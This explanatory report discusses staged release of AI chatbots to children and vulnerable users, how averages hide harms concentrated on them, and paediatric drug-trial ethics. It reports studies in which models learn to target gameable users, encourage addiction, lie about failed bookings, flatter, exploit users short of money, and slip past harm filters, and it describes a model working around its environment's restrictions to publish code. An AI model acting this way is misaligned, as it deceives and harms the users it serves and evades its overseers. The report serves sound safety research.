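# Staged access to AI chatbots for children and other vulnerable users as a source of alignment evidence

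## What staged access means and what counts as evidence of alignment

Companies that offer AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), must decide who may use them. For children, and for adults who are ill, isolated or in crisis, they must decide before anyone has good evidence of how a given model treats such people. One approach is staged access, in which the company admits one group, observes what happens, and only then decides about the next. These observations may also be evidence about the model's alignment, the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. In this setting, alignment means whether the model serves the interests of the person it is talking to.

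Most American minors already use chatbots. In March 2026 SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), and 67% had used one: 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15, and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a separate survey of 1,211 young people, in which 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of children by the age of 13 had used one. The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, concludes that age gating "doesn't appear to be working". NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives a higher figure of 90%, from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. The surveys differed in their samples and in how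 they defined use, but all put it at about two-thirds or more.

Much of this use is personal. Among the children in Common Sense Media's survey who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that 37% sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. It is much less clear whether such conversations help or harm. Students who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health, but Kayla Anderson, who leads the JED Foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show which came first. There is also little evidence on protective measures. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 empirical studies and found only proposed protections for most of the risks. Researchers had built few of the safeguards and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often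 measured whether the software worked rather than whether a child was safer.

If a company delays a product for minors, some minors will use the adult product in the meantime by giving a false age. The company will learn little from them because it does not know which users are minors.

### Staged deployment

Staged deployment means opening a product to one group of users at a time, with a decision to continue, change or stop between groups. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue of precautions written to support technical standards, recommends starting with a small, selected set of deployers (businesses that build on a model) because the developer can then update or withdraw every copy with little disruption, and any flaw that slips through harms fewer people. There is no standard interval between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists monitoring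 for malicious use and research on potential harms as work for that time, and notes that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

Companies have staged access by capability, region and user group. OpenAI staged by capability in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in increasing sizes, with 124 million parameters in February and 774 million in August. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are generally more capable. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that findings from the smaller models informed decisions about releasing the larger ones. Google staged by region when it launched Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* announced access in the United States and Britain first and other countries later.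 Google also staged by user group, opening Bard to adult accounts first and to teenagers in November 2023, according to Android Authority's *Google opens up Bard access to teens around the world* (2023).

Staging by capability shows what people do with a stronger model, and staging by region brings in new languages and laws. Only staging by user group can keep the model the same while changing who uses it, which is needed to test whether a model treats a 14-year-old as well as it treats a 40-year-old. In practice, these kinds of staging overlap. For example, Google is now gradually releasing Gemini to children under 13 whose parents turn it on, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Companies also update their models frequently. If the model changes between releases to two groups, a difference in behaviour may come from the update or from the users, and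 staging alone isn't enough to tell which.

The definition's last clause, about a decision between groups, excludes a launch that widens on a fixed calendar whatever happens, since such a launch has only an order of admission. In *How we've created a helpful and responsible Bard experience for teens*, Google's Tulsee Doshi (2023) announced the teenage stage of Bard and listed consultation with child-safety experts, feedback from teenagers, training to recognise unsuitable topics, and an introduction to the tool written for teenagers. These are sensible preparations, but the post reports no finding from the adult stage, so a reader cannot tell whether adult use informed the decision to admit teenagers.

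### Vulnerable users

A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most to be harmed by a given model behaviour because of age, illness, crisis, isolation or dependence. Which users are vulnerable depends on the behaviour. Flattery, for example, may be nearly harmless to an anxious person but dangerous to someone in a manic episode.

Laws and company rules mostly treat vulnerability as a fixed label for everyone under 18, rather than as a condition that comes and goes. Bioethicists have criticised this approach for years. *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* summarises Florencia Luna's objection that calling a whole group vulnerable stereotypes its members and treats the effects of their circumstances as part of their nature. Luna proposes layers of vulnerability instead. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains a layer as a disposition that raises a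 person's risk in a particular context, and a trigger as whatever turns that disposition into actual harm. A 15-year-old has the layer of age, a parent's illness may add another, and a late-night quarrel may be the trigger. A 45-year-old man who has lost his job and stopped sleeping may have several layers that are gone within months.

An age check can detect only a label. At best, it establishes that an account belongs to a 15-year-old and routes it to an under-18 mode, such as ChatGPT for Teens, which is a version of the chatbot with stricter rules and settings. It will always pass the sleepless man, correctly, because he is an adult. To notice that he is vulnerable, a service has to read the conversation. Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a scheme for doing this, which defines vulnerability as a state of compromised capacity for autonomy and grades it by level. One of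 its examples for the lowest level, "none", is a person who had a bad car accident three years ago, still gets nervous on motorways, and is doing well with a therapist. The scheme grades that person's present state, whereas a label would still mark them as vulnerable.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that protection should follow situations rather than groups, but that services should still keep group labels. Group membership would serve as a prior that raises the baseline of protection without fixing the response. It argues this with good reason, because some vulnerability doesn't show in what a person writes. A conversation monitor would find no sign of vulnerability in the messages of a lonely child who asks only about fractions, so the child's age is the only warning available.

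### Content failures and behavioural misalignment

Alignment evidence consists of observations that raise or lower confidence that a model acts in its users' interests. The requirement is stricter than it sounds, as ordinary probability shows:

odds after the observation = odds before × P(observation | the model serves its users) ÷ P(observation | it does not)

An observation is evidence about alignment only to the extent that an aligned model and a misaligned one would produce it with different probabilities. Suppose a lonely teenager writes that she would rather talk to the chatbot than accept an invitation to lunch. To use invented numbers, a model that serves her interests would encourage the lunch nine times in ten, while a model that fosters dependence would do so three times in ten. One encouraging reply then triples the odds that the model serves her interests. Now suppose that both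 models avoid obscene language 999 times in a thousand. A clean reply doesn't change the odds, and neither does a report that almost all replies were clean.

A content failure is a single output that breaks a content rule, such as graphic material shown to a minor. Behavioural misalignment with users is a tendency of the model to act against a user's interests, such as by flattering them, fostering dependence, reinforcing delusions or manipulating them. The two are easy to confuse, but a reviewer can find a content failure by reading one message, while behavioural misalignment may be visible only across many.

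A child's first evening with a chatbot could resemble either of two short transcripts from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). In that experiment, 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 read both transcripts, which are nearly equal in length and concern a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot mentions that AI has no feelings and offers general advice. In the other, it expresses hurt on her behalf, tells her "I'm always here to listen to you, anytime", and ends by promising to support her. Both encourage her to speak to the group. No line in either would trouble a parent much, and neither conversation is misaligned on its own.

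The experiment stopped after one conversation, so what follows is hypothetical. Suppose the student comes back every evening. She tells the chatbot that speaking up went badly, and it sympathizes. By the second week she opens the app before she writes to any friend. When a classmate invites her to lunch, she tells the chatbot she would rather stay in and talk to it. It answers that there is no pressure and that it is glad she feels comfortable. In the fifth week she writes that nobody else understands her, and the chatbot thanks her for her trust.

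A content filter that scores each message against a list of forbidden material passes all of this, because it contains no sex, violence, rudeness or mention of self-harm. Yet after the first evening the chatbot never pointed her towards another person, and it approved each time she withdrew further. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a sequence of outputs can deserve investigation even when each output is acceptable. Something like the student's history does occur. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers who use companion chatbots, and found comfort and rehearsal for real relationships alongside emotional dependence and disruption at school. Users reported guilt and grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. The posts show that dependence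 happens, but not how often, because people who post about a problem are not a representative sample of those who might have it.

User ratings will not necessarily catch the tendency either. Of the adolescents in the experiment who expressed a preference, 66.8% chose the warmer chatbot, compared with 53.4% of parents. The adolescents liked it more and felt closer to it, but Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in how helpful the two chatbots seemed. Those who preferred the warm style also had poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. The participants only read transcripts, and the correlation does not show that warmth harmed anybody. Still, a company that tuned its chatbot to teenagers' approval would disproportionately follow the preferences of those with the most reason to become attached.

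Behavioural misalignment is harder to see than a content failure such as nudity, but researchers can measure it. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or closeness. The simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots, and a second model scored the replies for concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores rose as conversations went on, and rose earlier and more sharply where the user sought dependence. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, later replies were also safer through the five further exchanges they tracked, so the chatbot's own earlier words were part of the cause.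 The researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, and the chatbots date from 2025 or before, so the scores don't estimate how current products behave. Clinicians rating the same replies agreed with one another only modestly (a correlation of 0.41), which should concern anyone who has to judge such evidence.

A chatbot can also produce unsuitable content without being ill-disposed towards the child. Common Sense Media found that 17% of children who had used chatbots had seen something they felt was not all right or not meant for their age. A chatbot that answers a homework question about a massacre in too much detail has broken a content rule while trying to help, and the lapse is little evidence of its disposition towards the child. Sometimes one message has both faults. In one case that Saha and colleagues collected, a chatbot threatened self-harm when a user tried to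 leave.

### How staging yields evidence

Staged access can produce evidence of alignment in two ways. Evidence from earlier groups informs the decision whether to admit later ones, and admitting a vulnerable group brings out behaviour that other users do not elicit.

OpenAI has made a principle of learning from earlier groups, which it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent case in which the company let some of its own staff use a model built for long tasks without supervision. The model did things that the tests before release had not caught, including working around the restrictions on its computing environment to publish code on a public site. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents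 into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited use. This is a company's account of its own conduct, and the users were engineers, but it does establish that a small first stage can reveal failures that testing missed, early enough to change the next decision.

Evidence from one group supports conclusions about another only if the groups are alike in whatever matters. Regulators face the same difficulty when they use adult drug trials to decide about children. A million adult conversations with no sign that a model fosters dependence can push the estimated rate of that behaviour among adults close to zero. They constrain the rate among teenagers only if teenagers write the sorts of things that adults write. If the behaviour is triggered by a message that hardly any adult sends, more adult conversations will not help to estimate how often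 it occurs among teenagers.

Admitting a vulnerable group yields its own evidence because the same chatbot can behave differently with different users. As a control, Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly less concerning. *Beyond Her* (2026) similarly reports that, among users of role-play companion chatbots, the more vulnerable groups had more volatile emotions and consistently lower mood during use than the healthy group. This is weaker evidence about the chatbots, since people with psychological problems may have lower mood whatever they are using.

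Unlike evidence from earlier groups, this kind of evidence puts vulnerable people at risk, because if the behaviour appears only once they have access, they are the first to encounter it. Tests with simulated users can reveal some of it earlier, to the extent that simulated users write like real ones.

An adults-only stage also includes children who gave a false birth date and adults in crisis, whom an age check does not exclude. The company's records may therefore already contain, unlabelled, some of what it hopes to learn by admitting teenagers. Comparing conversations from before and after teenagers are formally admitted will therefore tend to understate the difference they make.

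## Why averages hide failures concentrated in vulnerable users

A company that has opened a chatbot to one group of users will usually sum up the results as a rate, the share of conversations in which the model did something harmful. Suppose it has decided to admit the next group if that rate is below 1%. Suppose also that 2% of users are vulnerable to a particular behaviour and meet it in 20% of their conversations, while everyone else meets it in 0.1%. If all users talk equally often, the overall rate is

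0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.4% + 0.098% ≈ 0.5%

The model's overall rate of bad conversations is well below the 1% threshold. Yet vulnerable users, who make up 2% of users, have bad conversations 200 times as often as other users and account for about 80% of the total. If the rate among other users stayed the same, the rate among vulnerable users could rise to 45% before the overall rate reached 1%.

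Reading a sample of conversations may not reveal the problem either. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 conversations with vulnerable users, of which four would be bad, and one of the other 980 would be bad too. A reviewer who didn't know which users were vulnerable would see five scattered failures. Even if the reviewer knew, 20 conversations are so few that the true failure rate for vulnerable users could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. To measure that rate well, the company has to sample the vulnerable group deliberately.

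These numbers are invented. There is, however, a known way for training to produce this kind of pattern.

### How training on approval can single out some users

After a chatbot's initial training, developers adjust it by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies and makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scores often come from paid raters, but users' own reactions are cheaper and more plentiful. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from ChatGPT. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes another system, RLUF, which learned to predict positive reactions in live traffic. Its developers reported a gain with real users, but also pressure towards replies that scored well at the expense of helpfulness and safety.

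The replies users approve of are usually good for them, but not always. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, users ask about something harmful they are tempted to do. Most approve of a candid reply, but a few approve of being told to go ahead.

| How the model replies | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
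| Candid with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Validates everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Validates only vulnerable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Training that maximises average approval favours the behaviour in the last row. The gain over candour with everyone is only 1.2 percentage points, but it stays positive however few vulnerable users there are, because approval from other users stays the same. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the model's input contains some cue that separates the two kinds of user and the model occasionally produces a validating reply that training can reinforce.

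Without such a cue, the model must answer both kinds of user the same way. With these numbers, validation would be the better strategy only if more than half of the people sending a given message were vulnerable.

### An early demonstration with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the idea with language models playing the users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and placed it in four settings:

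- In therapy talk, the user describes a problem such as gambling, smoking or anger, and wants to give in to it.
- In booking assistance, the user wants a flight, a hotel room or a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
- In action advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, then decides, and has a good experience if they do it.
- In political questions, the user's opinion is evident from the question.

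The settings supplied about 128,000 different openings. Another language model rated the replies from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two replies to the same message. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

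When harmful replies could win over every simulated user, harmful behaviour grew within a few cycles. The therapy chatbot encouraged users' addictions, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The advice chatbot left out the risks of what the user was considering, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

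Few real populations are so uniform, so the researchers varied the mix of users in therapy talk. Most users now rewarded good advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called gameable, rewarded encouragement to do harm. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and still advised the rest appropriately. In one comparison, a model trained with 10% gameable users advised an exhausted restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine. When his notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him that he needed a small dose to keep his job. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it challenged the belief that he needed the drug to keep his job.

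Those notes, which the chatbot received as its memory of the user, were how it told people apart. They described gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent, which comes close to handing the model the answer. Williams and colleagues therefore tried weaker cues, with gameable users making up half the population:

- When the notes differed only in a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the model learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful.
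- When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to separate users in a single exchange but managed it easily in two.
- When the openings were identical, so that only the user's later message could give them away, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with other users.

The colour result is most relevant to admitting teenagers. A cue does not have to be related to vulnerability, as long as it correlates with what a user rewards. Slang or mentions of homework might work as well as a stated age.

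Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards, one of which was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, even when such examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity. A company relying on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked. The tests were poor at detecting the targeting anyway, because general test questions do not contain the cue that sets it off. When 2% of users were gameable, the model that targeted them scored the same as the original.

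The other safeguard was a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations from the training data when it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. The filter had trouble detecting this subtler tactic, so the training continued to reward it. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

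The experiment shows that targeting can emerge from an ordinary training signal without anyone asking for it. It does not estimate how often this happens in commercial products. The users were simulated, the researchers wrote the gameable ones to reward harm, and the models were small ones from 2024.

### Later evidence

The best-known commercial case was an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more flattering. OpenAI concluded that its changes, which included new use of user feedback, had together weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests before launch had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in trials seemed to like it. Such trials compare average approval, which is what training on user feedback raises. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* likewise found higher approval ratings for conversations that could distort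 a user's judgment. But neither finding shows that a model targeted particular users. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A closer test of targeting had mixed results. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a published method that trains empathetic chatbots using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. In the method's standard pool of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50%, then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Reddit's readers had judged half of the posters at fault.

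When the model had no information about what users wanted, it became more likely to side with all of them, not just the validation-seekers. The original model told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers in the training pool, and did not rise when the pool had none. Asking for honesty gave posters no measurable protection. The increase was 11 points for those who asked the model to say if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

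When the training stated each user's goal in words, targeting returned. The model sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault posters less often than the original model had. The later experiment therefore agrees with Williams and colleagues only when the cue is plain. Its results also differ from the simple arithmetic above, which predicts no change while validation-seekers are a minority. One likely reason is that the model seldom produced a challenging reply during training, so users who wanted one had little to reward. A meaningless tag, an arbitrary cue like the favourite colour, produced no targeting in the single run that tried it, but that run was unusual in other ways, so it remains unclear whether arbitrary cues can lead to targeting.

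A model that becomes readier to tell all users they were not at fault still hurts some of them more than others. The trained models said this to more people who were at fault, and also to more people who were not, who lose nothing by hearing it. An average would count the additional correct answers as an improvement, even though the wrong ones harmed people who needed to hear that they were at fault. Scores on standard tests of flattery and empathy again barely changed. The experiment covers one kind of training, with simulated users and small models.

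### The same answer for different users

The same answer can also be safe for most people and dangerous for a few. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A language model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one. Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". The same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients and scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

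Because real users may explain their circumstances, the researchers also tested questions that included one, three or five facts about the client. They chose either the facts that professionals thought most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists mostly overlapped. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings made without a profile. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because the researchers did not check the rating model against human experts.

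*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond when they are given the relevant fact about a user. Its test, U-SafeBench, pairs 157 user profiles with 1,507 requests that are harmless from most people but risky from that user, such as an order for beer from someone who is pregnant. Some of the profiles are criminal records, so the test also covers danger to others. The 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, refused 18.6% of the risky requests on average. When the researchers substituted the profile of a healthy adult in 429 requests from the same pool, the models refused 18.4%. The profile therefore made almost no difference on average, although the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the risky requests and 30.5% of those with the healthy adult's profile.

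Newer models make more use of information about the user. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), eight leading models that accept images gave much safer replies when they had the user's background. Without it, none could reliably infer a hidden vulnerability from the picture and the conversation.

This seems to be a reason to tell the model as much as possible about each user, but such information can also lead a model to give worse answers.

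### Worse answers for users with less education or weaker English

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on the same 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying only a short user biography placed before each question. On the misconception questions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English, and the largest drop was for a person who was both. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. The biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect,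 and all three models are now old.

Later audits suggest that the effect depends on the model, the question and how users reveal their identity. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and a LLaMA model never refused when users of different identities asked for career advice, though the tone of the replies differed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who state their identity with users who only write in a dialect, across more than 24,000 responses from two open models. Refusals rose when users stated "I'm Black" but fell almost to zero when they wrote the instruction in African American English, although the replies to dialect were also less sanitised on sensitive subjects. An audit that relies on stated identities could therefore mislead a company about how its model treats most users, who never state theirs.

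Weak English affects answers even when the model is given no biography of the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real writing requests in Chinese and had a model translate each into English at several levels of skill, from very poor to excellent. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. A one-point improvement on a four-point scale for a skill such as vocabulary or mechanics (spelling and punctuation) was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five. For comparison, answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The differences are modest, and the automatic judge that scored the answers agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55).

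Answer quality also varies with the language of the conversation. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge's bias against Hindi explained the lower scores, the researchers translated some answers between English and Hindi. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English.

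### What a gap between groups can show

Suppose the company breaks down its results and finds the 20% and the 0.1%. The gap could have causes other than a disposition to treat vulnerable users badly. Their conversations may be harder, since a message from someone in despair leaves more room for error than a request for a recipe. The model may also be less competent at handling the way they write. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training data over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries, which would produce worse answers for others without any tendency to treat them badly. Any of these explanations may be reason enough to delay admission. But the cause still matters, because a disposition is more likely to reappear in untested situations, while more or better data may fix a lack of competence.

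To rule out harder conversations, a tester can keep the request the same and change only what the model knows about the user. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with 15 models acting as customer assistants. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they recorded which of two options a model recommended when left to itself, and then secretly instructed it to promote the other. Each customer message had a twin that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers counted how often the reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, and computed

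targeting = (rate with the goal − rate without it, for vulnerable customers) − (rate with the goal − rate without it, for their twins)

Subtracting within each bracket removes what a model says to such customers even without the goal. Subtracting one bracket from the other removes the effect the goal has on customers in general, leaving only the extra exploitation of vulnerable customers that the goal brings out.

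Across 619,600 replies, 12 of the 15 models exploited distress or lack of money. When one model had no goal to promote, it recommended a $420 refund every time. When told to promote a $150 voucher, it advised a customer to take the voucher because money was tight. In the nine open models, financial strain raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points and distress by 6.7, compared with matched messages without those cues, while having nobody to talk to made no difference. This behaviour isn't inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers short of money less than their matched counterparts. Because the business instructed the models to promote the goal, the test measures how readily they will exploit a vulnerability under such an instruction, not whether they would do so unprompted.

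To tell whether a model fails a user because it lacks competence, evaluators can check whether it does the same task properly for somebody else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude withheld answers from some users that it gave correctly to others, so it did not lack the knowledge. The direction of the errors can also show whether competence is the problem. If the models that Zhang and colleagues trained had become worse at recognising fault, they would have sided with at-fault posters more often and with blameless ones less often. Instead they sided with both more often and distinguished between them at least as well as before, so they had become more ready to agree without losing skill.

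Matched messages also have limits. Sometimes the replies should differ, as when a pregnant user orders beer, so raters need to know the user's circumstances. Pairs can also include only messages that both kinds of user might plausibly send, which excludes some of what children write. A company can still submit those messages from both an account marked as a minor's and one marked as an adult's, but this tests only whether the label changes the reply, and a model could respond equally badly to the child under both labels.

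## How medicine decides when to test drugs on children

A company that has only observed adults using its chatbot has to guess about children. Drug regulators have faced a similar gap for decades. A new drug usually reaches them with evidence from adults, and they must decide how much more evidence its maker needs from children and how much risk children may face in providing it. For a long time, trials usually excluded children. Doctors gave them the drugs anyway, so children were still exposed to the risks, which hardly anyone recorded.

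### The US rules as a decision procedure

The United States has two nearly identical sets of rules for research on children, both called Subpart D. One covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. The other, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations*, covers trials of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Neither set generally applies to a company that tests an ordinary chatbot with its own money.

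Under both sets of rules, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that vets research before it starts, has to place a study in one of four categories. FDA's *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022), a draft guide to applying the rules, describes two steps that belong with that choice. Together they make a procedure:

1. Ask whether the study needs children at all. If adults can answer the question, stop.
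2. Divide the study into its parts, and ask of each part whether it could directly benefit the child who undergoes it.
3. If a part carries no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than the risk of daily life or routine examinations, the IRB can approve it with or without a benefit.
4. If the risk is greater but the part offers a prospect of direct benefit, the IRB can approve it when the expected benefit justifies the risk and the balance is at least as good for the child as the available alternatives.
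5. If the risk is greater and there is no such prospect, the IRB can approve only a minor increase over minimal risk. The experience must also resemble what these children already go through or can expect to, and the study must be likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition of theirs.
6. Anything else goes to the government. A panel of experts advises, the public comments, and the HHS secretary or the FDA commissioner decides.

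What the family must agree to depends on the category.

| Category | Parents' permission | Child's assent |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | One parent can be enough | Needed if the child is capable, though the IRB may waive it if the study would otherwise be impracticable and the waiver does the child no harm |
| Greater risk with a prospect of direct benefit | One parent can be enough | Needed if the child is capable, unless the benefit is important to the child's health and available only in the study |
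| Minor increase over minimal risk | Both parents, with exceptions such as death or sole custody | Needed if the child is capable |
| Referral to the national panel | Both parents, with the same exceptions | Needed if the child is capable |

Assent means that the child actively agrees, so failing to object is not enough. The IRB judges whether children are capable of assent from their age, maturity and psychological state, and the FDA puts the usual starting age at about seven. Researchers tend to set it later. *Placebo in Paediatric Clinical Trials* (Parry, Abelian and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 100 researchers whose typical answers were 10 for assent and 14 for full consent. If a child refuses, an IRB can still let the trial go ahead on a parent's permission alone when it offers an important benefit that is otherwise unavailable. HHS also allows an IRB to waive parental permission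 where it would not protect the child, as in a study of abused or neglected children, provided that another safeguard replaces it.

The second step stops researchers from using a benefit in one part of a study to justify a risk in another. In a placebo-controlled trial, the children who receive the real drug may benefit from it, but those who receive the placebo don't, so the IRB must judge the placebo group's risks separately. A short course of sugar pills poses minimal risk, while inserting a catheter in a central vein only to deliver a placebo generally exceeds even a minor increase over minimal risk. If the trial withholds an effective treatment, the IRB must count that as a risk too.

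Other examples from the FDA show roughly how procedures are classified. A single blood draw, a chest X-ray or a survey may be minimal risk. Collecting urine through a catheter may be a minor increase over minimal risk, and so may a single dose of an experimental drug about which enough is known. A liver biopsy done only for research is more than a minor increase. One MRI scan could be minimal risk, but sedating the child for it probably makes it at least a minor increase.

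Evidence from animals or early adult studies may be enough to show that a trial offers a prospect of direct benefit, even before anyone has proved that the drug works in adults. The benefit must come from the drug itself, not from extras such as a free medical check-up, and the dose and duration must be sufficient to help. A single dose given only to measure how quickly a child's body clears a drug offers no direct benefit, so it falls under the stricter limit in the fifth step. A longer course may pass under the looser test in the fourth step, even though it exposes the child to far more of the drug.

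Few studies go to the national panel and on to a public meeting. The FDA lists five that did so between 2004 and 2017, and at least two of them gave drugs to healthy children. One gave a single dose of a stimulant to healthy children as a comparison group in a brain-imaging study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The other gave a drug to healthy brothers and sisters before they donated bone marrow. A local IRB can approve a minor increase over minimal risk only for children who have the condition under study or are at risk of it, so it often can't approve studies that expose healthy children to that much risk.

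### The dispute over daily life

Much of this procedure depends on what counts as minimal risk, for which the regulations give no number. The critique *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* explains that the rules deliberately leave the threshold to each IRB, so different boards apply it differently. *The ethics of psychopharmacological research in legal minors* points out that definitions also vary between countries.

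Comparing the risks of research with those of daily life doesn't settle which risks are acceptable, because children's daily lives vary enormously. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that the standard, read literally, would let researchers expose children in a war zone to great risks for other people's benefit. South Africa's Medical Research Council therefore refers to daily life in a stable society. The FDA refers to average, healthy children who live in safe environments, and compares each child with others of the same age and stage of development.

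Even after choosing the right children for comparison, it is not obvious why a risk that is common in daily life should be acceptable in research. In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) examines the usual answer, which is that an hour in the clinic replaces an hour in the playground, so the child's total risk stays about the same. Binik objects that some research risks last longer than the visit. A child who cycles home with an experimental drug still in her blood faces the risks of both the drug and cycling.

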